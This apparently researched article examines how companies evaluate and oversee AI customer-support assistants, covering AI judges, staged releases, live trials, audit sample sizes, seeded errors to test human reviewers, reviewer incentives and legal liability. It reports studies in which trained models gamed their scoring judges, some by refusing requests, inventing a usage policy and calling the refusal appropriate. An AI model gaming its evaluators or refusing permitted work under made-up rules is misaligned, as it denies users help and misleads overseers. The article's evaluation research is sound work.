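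AI judges also agree with human raters more on some questions than on others. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. Kappa between the AI judge and human raters was 0.400 on whether the retrieved text supported an answer and 0.144 on whether the answer was correct. The judge was more generous than the human raters on correctness. It received the same retrieved text as the assistant. On the refund ticket, that text could be the old help article, which fully supports a $600 refund.

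*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites research in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathetic communication. It recommends using AI scores to supplement human ratings rather than replace them. This approach seems right for customer support too, and a company should measure agreement separately for amounts, policy and tone.

### When the judge learns from the same approvals

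When the writing model and the judge are both trained on agents' mistaken approvals, the judge will give a higher score to a version that repeats the mistake more often. Making the judge match the agents more closely won't help, because it will then reproduce their mistake more reliably.

Airbnb's trained judge and writing model also both started from Mistral models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture tend to share more errors. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias. AI judges often favoured models that had learned from the judge's own writing. This bias was strong in most of the comparisons but almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Neither study tested Airbnb's system, so the size of any such bias in it is unknown.

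One version of Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for entertainment, was rated highly by the company's scoring model but did poorly in live use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scoring model rated this version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on users' prompts. In a live trial, the share of people engaging barely changed, and the amount of engagement among them fell by 2.9 percent. Results on internal testers' prompts had been a useful warning, because the same scoring model rated the new version higher in only 43.7 percent of those comparisons. Meta now treats a rate above 65 percent as a sign that a version may have learned to get high scores from the scoring model rather than to write better replies.

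Models can learn to fool stronger judges too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to earn high scores from judges that reason before they answer. Some of the models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. This also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, one small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

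The judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not reveal the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on stored pairs of stories, but training with judges that gave only a verdict produced better story-writing models in seven of eight settings, as rated by a larger AI judge.

The risk is probably lower for Airbnb's writing model, because it mostly imitates replies, while these experiments trained models directly on a judge's scores. A judge that checks amounts against the current policy and the booking would still test a new version better than one that predicts what agents prefer.

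### Blind review and limited release

T-Tech's quality department provides a more independent check than the agents who approve the assistant's proposals. According to Borovkov and colleagues, twelve trained evaluators each scored 100 randomly chosen chats a day on a scale from 0 to 100. Three evaluators scored each chat. If the blinding worked as intended, they didn't know each other's scores or how much the AI had done. Their scores agreed well, with a correlation of about 0.8.

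The "resolution correctness" score measures more than correctness. Evaluators deduct points for misinformation and wrong transfers, but also for grammar mistakes, dry phrases and failing to greet the customer. An assistant that is always polite could therefore make more factual errors than a person and get the same average score. Reporting misinformation separately would solve this problem.

After offline tests and review, a company can release the new version to a small share of customers. Nubank launched each version of its card-delivery assistant to 1 percent of traffic and then expanded it. A limited release affects few customers and quickly reveals a broken tool or a jump in transfers to human agents, but it is poor at finding rare errors. If a company has 10,000 chats a day and releases a version to 1 percent of them, an error that affects one chat in 1,000 will appear about once every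 ten days.

Nubank later compared versions using randomly assigned customers, and the results were encouraging. The satisfaction score below is based on how likely customers are to recommend the service after a support chat, and the self-service rate is the share of issues resolved without a human. All figures are in percentage points.

| Assistant | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
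|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

An assistant can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to people, but self-service would then usually fall. Self-service rose in four of the five cases. The gain for card delivery is large partly because the first version could only search documents and transfer the customer. The last column is harder to interpret because human experts receive the cases that the AI hands over, which are probably more difficult.

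Gupta and colleagues argue that their AI judges predict live results. The two card-delivery versions with the largest drops in judged failures (20 to 25 points) also had the largest gains in satisfaction. This is good evidence that the judges are useful, but successive versions also gained new tools, such as parcel tracking and card reissue, which could have improved both scores even if the judges were crude. The team also used the judges to drop unpromising versions before release, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked those versions.

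### T-Tech's three live trials

T-Tech randomly assigned customers to different workflows and measured how much time agents actively spent on each customer. A chat the assistant finished alone counted as zero time.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Average time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents only, against selective automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 to 139.15 seconds | 39% |
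| Scripted chatbot with human backup, against selective automation | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 to 104.72 seconds | 16% |
| Agent confirms the final step, against automatic completion | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 to 150.13 seconds | 20% |

Borovkov and colleagues report the last reduction as 25 percent, but their averages give 20 percent. They may have mistakenly divided the time saved by the new time instead of the old one, which would give 25 percent.

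The savings are large and statistically significant, with a likely range of 35 to 42 percent in the first trial. The average time for selective automation ranged from 105 to 150 seconds across the three trials, presumably because the tickets differed, so comparing one month's average with another's could easily have given the wrong answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns about the same problem in limited releases, where the incoming cases may be changing during the test. Random assignment helps because a change such as a new refund rule affects both groups at once.

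A live trial can rank two versions differently from an offline test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two models both succeed on 90 percent of routine writing requests, but the newer one succeeds on 70 percent of difficult requests and the older one on 30 percent. The newer model's first replies are so good that users bring it harder requests next. Its overall success rate is therefore lower, at 81.1 percent compared with 86.7 percent for the older model, even though it is never worse on the same kind of request. Support agents might also start using a better assistant on harder tickets, so a company should compare results within each type of ticket.

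### What "no significant difference" leaves open

T-Tech found no statistically significant change in resolution correctness in any of the three trials. This rules out a disastrous drop, but it doesn't prove that quality stayed the same, because a real difference can go undetected when too few chats are reviewed. Borovkov and colleagues don't publish the average scores or their margins of error.

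In their plan, they assumed a standard deviation of 30 points in the scores. If evaluators reviewed 400 chats a day from each group for seven days, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 1.6 points, so a fall of one point could go undetected. If each serious failure turned a perfect score into zero, a one-point fall would mean one more failure in every 100 chats. With one chat per customer, that is 155 more failures in a group of 15,500.

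A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version's quality is close enough to the old one's. The company decides in advance how large a fall it would accept, then checks that the whole likely range for the change is better than that limit. Suppose the limit is a one-point fall, and the trial finds a fall of 0.2 points with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The likely range runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 1.4. The new version hasn't passed, even though the difference isn't statistically significant, because the range includes falls of more than one point.

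### Watching each type of issue

Monitoring has to continue after a successful trial because policies and tickets change. An overall average can hide a serious problem with one type of ticket. Suppose refunds make up 5 percent of tickets and the error rate on every type is 2 percent. If a rule change pushes the error rate on refunds to 12 percent, the overall rate rises only to 2.5 percent. T-Tech tracks each type of issue and returns a failing one to human review, which would make such a change easier to see.

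The choice of measure matters as much as the grouping. *SAGE* (2026) describes a fault in a job-search service that raised a measure of poor search results by 40 percent in a week but barely changed the ratio of jobs users dismissed to jobs they applied for. Overgenerous refunds could likewise have little effect on satisfaction and repeat contacts, so monitoring should include checking random replies against policy.

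Rolling back to the previous version stops a fault that the new version introduced. It doesn't help if the fault comes from a policy change, since the older model probably follows the old rule too. Engineers also need to remove the approvals that agents gave to the faulty version's drafts, or the next round of training may bring the fault back.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen replies are all correct is:

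(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of replies contain errors, the chance of finding none in n random replies is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if auditors check n random replies and find no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. With 300 error-free replies, the limit is 1 percent. To get below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000. Airbnb's 40 agents annotated about 440 cases a day in the pilot, so 3,000 cases would take them roughly a week.

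One error in those 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 60 percent, the company needs 5,000 apparently clean cases to support the original limit, which is one reason to test the auditors too. A limit for all tickets doesn't apply to each type. If 5 percent of the 3,000 cases are refunds, the company has checked 150 refunds and can only conclude that fewer than 2 percent of all refunds are wrong.

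The audit result applies only to the version that produced the replies. Retraining can introduce an error that the previous version never made, so the company has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Zhao and colleagues list weekly updates for Airbnb's method. At that rate, a team the size of the pilot's would finish auditing each version at about the time the next one replaced it.

Engineers could save some work by running the audited tickets through the new version and checking only the replies whose facts or promises changed. But a new refund rule would make some unchanged replies wrong, so auditors would have to recheck those too.

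## Keeping human review reliable as the assistant changes

An audit of sent replies shows how many errors reached customers, but not how many wrong drafts the support agents stopped or whether they would stop the next version's mistakes. To find that out, a company has to test the agents on drafts whose errors it already knows, and repeat the test when the assistant changes.

### Planting errors on purpose

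The most direct test uses seeded errors. The company takes a draft that correctly offers a $300 refund, changes the amount to $600 and shows it to an agent like any other draft. If the agent tries to send it, the software holds the message, reveals the test and restores the original draft for the agent to review. The customer waits a little longer but won't see the wrong amount unless the software fails. The company must also keep the altered drafts out of its training data. Otherwise, when an agent misses the error, the next model will be trained to imitate it.

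Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the planted image removed. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

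Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security in covert tests, so the scores were informative. But screeners did better on planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79 percent of the items. Some planted images are probably too easy. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. A support draft that promises "half of your payment, $600" to someone who paid $600 would have the same problem.

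Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest making realistic tests by altering a good answer or by reusing a real AI mistake that somebody corrected. Corrected mistakes look natural, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. A company that used nothing else would probably overestimate its catch rate, so it should add errors that agents approved and that audits or complaints later revealed.

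The test also needs some drafts that the company knows are correct, because an agent who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

### What 42 out of 60 means

Suppose agents catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70 percent. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

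Here p is 0.7, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which gives a range of 57.5 to 80.1 percent. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong and agents needlessly reject 20 percent of the correct ones, as in the earlier example, that range would mean that between 2.7 and 5.6 percent of approvals are wrong. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeded errors.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It is valid if the seeded errors resemble the assistant's real ones and each test is independent. Showing 60 agents the same out-of-date refund, when they have all read the same help article, would reveal little about whether they catch other mistakes.

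Scoring individual agents takes far more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For scores with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the period.

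If 3 percent of drafts contain seeded errors, an agent who reviews 50 drafts a day would take about three months to see 100 of those errors. A team of 40 such agents would see 60 in a day. Seeded errors can therefore be used to measure how well a team catches mistakes quickly, but they are a poor basis for ranking or punishing individual agents.

### Why the estimate expires

Suppose 40 of the 60 seeded errors were slips that an agent could check against the booking, such as a wrong date, and the other 20 were outdated refund rules. Suppose also that agents caught 38 of the slips but only four of the outdated rules. The table applies those catch rates to 1,000 drafts from each of two versions of the assistant.

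| Version | Slips | Old rules | Errors caught | Errors missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 30 | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| New | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The new version makes 44 percent fewer errors, but customers receive almost as many as before, because it mostly stopped making the mistakes that agents were already catching. The agents are as skilled as they were, but they now catch a smaller share of the errors. A company that still assumed they catch 70 percent would expect them to miss only 15.

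Agents may also become less watchful as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the images showed one, individual students missed 51 percent of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. A majority vote usually won't catch an error that most reviewers overlook.

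In a second experiment, 290 people labelled cell images on a crowdsourcing platform. For every participant, a fifth of the unlabelled images were cancerous, but the researchers varied the share among the test images that came with feedback. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images were cancerous than when a fifth were, but raised more false alarms. The misses carried over into image classifiers trained on the labels. When a fifth of the test images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28 percent of cancerous cells, and the classifiers missed 24 percent.

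Seeded errors can improve vigilance as well as measure it, but perhaps only for the kinds of error the company plants. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Extra trials with planted targets and feedback helped them find the planted letter in ordinary trials, but when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. So planting wrong dates probably won't make support agents look harder for outdated refund rules.

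The wider evidence for planted targets is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier study tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these bursts also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

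All of these experiments involved searching images. Spotting an old refund rule means comparing a sentence with a policy, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for support agents. The effect is still a good reason to renew the seeded errors with each version of the assistant. If seeding itself keeps agents alert, the measured catch rate holds only while seeding continues.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first decision

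Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A company can look for other mistakes by giving a random sample of drafts to a second agent, who should see the original draft but not the first agent's edits or decision.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested blinded and open second checks with people searching images for a rare letter. Individuals working alone found 40 percent of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's results found 71 percent between them, in about twice the total time. In a second experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from a partner, and searched for less time than the first person did. Those pairs still found more than people working alone, so an open second check is better than none.

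A blind second review also helps estimate how many errors both agents missed. Suppose two agents review the same 1,000 drafts. The first correctly flags 60 as wrong and the second 50, with 40 flagged by both. The first agent caught 40 of the second agent's 50, which suggests that the first agent catches 80 percent of wrong drafts and that there are 60 / 0.8 = 75 in total. Together they found 70, so they probably missed about five.

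This calculation assumes that an error one agent misses is no harder for the other to find. If another 25 drafts follow an old rule and neither agent knows it has changed, the true total is 100 and the first agent's catch rate is 60 percent, but the calculation would still give 80 percent. Someone who knows the current policy has to plant that kind of error or check for it directly.

### Answering without a draft

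The company can also withhold the draft on a random share of tickets, let agents answer from scratch, and compare their replies with the hidden drafts to find omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal work, argues that a document doesn't show what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

That claim may be too strong for short replies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

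Replies written without a draft also give the company training examples that don't copy the assistant's latest mistakes, but they take agents longer. In T-Tech's first live trial, agents spent an average of 88 seconds more on each customer in the human-only group than on each in the automated group. At that rate, withholding drafts on 500 of 10,000 tickets would add about 12 hours of work. A drafting assistant probably saves less time per ticket than T-Tech's system, so withholding its drafts would add less.

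Another reason to withhold drafts is to preserve agents' skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people learn when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. The share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. Agents would need more practice as the assistant improves. For example, if φ is ten times γ, the required share is 50 percent when the AI fails on 10 percent of cases and 83 percent when it fails on 2 percent.

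The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers a version in which people learn something from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from this as from dealing with failures, the required share in this example rises only from 15 to 16 percent as the AI improves.

The outages at the business software company suggested that agents can become faster by learning from an assistant, but a fast agent may still have forgotten how to work out a refund.

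It takes less work to have the agent establish the most important fact before the draft appears. On a refund ticket, the agent could check the booking and enter $300 before seeing the draft. If the refund in the draft is $600, the software can flag the difference. This should limit the confirmation bias found in the experiment with GPT-4's answers, because the agent doesn't start from the assistant's answer. It adds a step to every ticket, so it makes most sense for refunds and other costly promises. There appears to be no published trial of this method with support agents.

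### Using what happens later

Reversed refunds, repeat contacts and complaints are another check on approvals. Using them takes none of the agent's time during the chat, but someone has to link each outcome to the right draft.

These outcomes arrive late. If customers have 30 days to dispute a refund and the company updates its assistant every week, it will have released four newer versions before the first version's results are complete. These outcomes also miss overpayments that customers don't report.

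### Time, pay and fatigue

Careful review takes effort, and agents have less reason to review carefully as the assistant improves. Yin and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose careful reading raises an agent's chance of catching a wrong draft from zero to 70 percent, and the company pays a $1 bonus for every correct reply. When 10 percent of drafts are wrong, careful reading earns the agent an average of 7 cents more per draft. When 1 percent are wrong, it earns only 0.7 cents more, and the company would need to pay a $10 bonus to keep the incentive the same.

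Paying reviewers for correct answers on random spot checks has the same weakness, because a reviewer who approved every reply without reading it would still be right most of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that if payment depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors approach zero.

Their solution is to plant errors in some drafts and pay reviewers for catching them. If the company plants errors in 3 percent of drafts and pays $3.33 for each one caught, careful reading again earns 7 cents per draft on average, however rare the assistant's own mistakes become.

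The proof assumes that people weigh effort against pay rationally, and the experiments used simulated workers. Results from real people are mixed. A small bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference in the experiment on emissions figures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets in a visual search task, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

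Time targets can cancel the effect of an annotation bonus. Airbnb's form took an agent about an hour a day at the median times. If an employer counts that hour toward the agent's handling time, the agent has an incentive to click through the form without much thought. The employer can instead set aside time for annotation and accept that the team will answer fewer tickets.

Breaks may help too, though it's unclear how often agents need them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Cymek's participants worked faster as the first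 experiment went on, and the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly. Support agents switch between reading, searching and writing, so limits for X-ray screening may not suit them.

Airbnb's pilot was too short to show how fatigue builds up. Zhao and colleagues suggest rotating annotation among agents, adjusting workloads, scheduling breaks, and offering training and incentives, but they didn't test any of these. They also acknowledge that the pilot covered only English-language support and didn't establish how well the method would work with larger groups of agents. A catch rate measured in English may not hold in other languages, where the assistant could make different mistakes.

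### Training a system that may take over the work

At T-Tech, agents' approvals train the model that decides when the assistant can act alone. Borovkov and colleagues say that the company built the system to serve more customers rather than to cut staff. The company's training describes agents' new role as "AI editors" who review and refine what the system produces. Agents reportedly responded well and found routine work less burdensome.

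This account comes from the company and includes no survey figures or staffing data. It may well be accurate, because many people would be glad to stop clicking through the same screens. But the system completed 45 percent of sessions without an agent, so a company whose customer base stopped growing would need fewer agents.

Agents who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to reject good drafts, since rejections make the system less likely to act alone, and agents under pressure to finish quickly have a reason to approve bad ones. Neither company reports testing for these effects. Giving agents some drafts known to be correct and some with deliberate errors would help reveal both, but agents may see such tests as surveillance. They would have less to fear if the company promised to use only team-wide results and said what will happen to their jobs as automation expands.

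### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act addresses this kind of loop, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias and overriding the output when needed. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence future inputs.

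The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary customer support but includes some related tasks, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. It also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a company that used AI to score its agents' reviews could come under the high-risk rules even if its drafting assistant did not. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

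Companies can be liable for wrong replies even without a law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

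The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. An agent's approval probably wouldn't protect a company in a similar case, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. But Moffatt had bought plane tickets relying on the chatbot's answer. The guest on the refund ticket had cancelled before anyone promised her $600, so she would find it harder to show that the promise had cost her anything.
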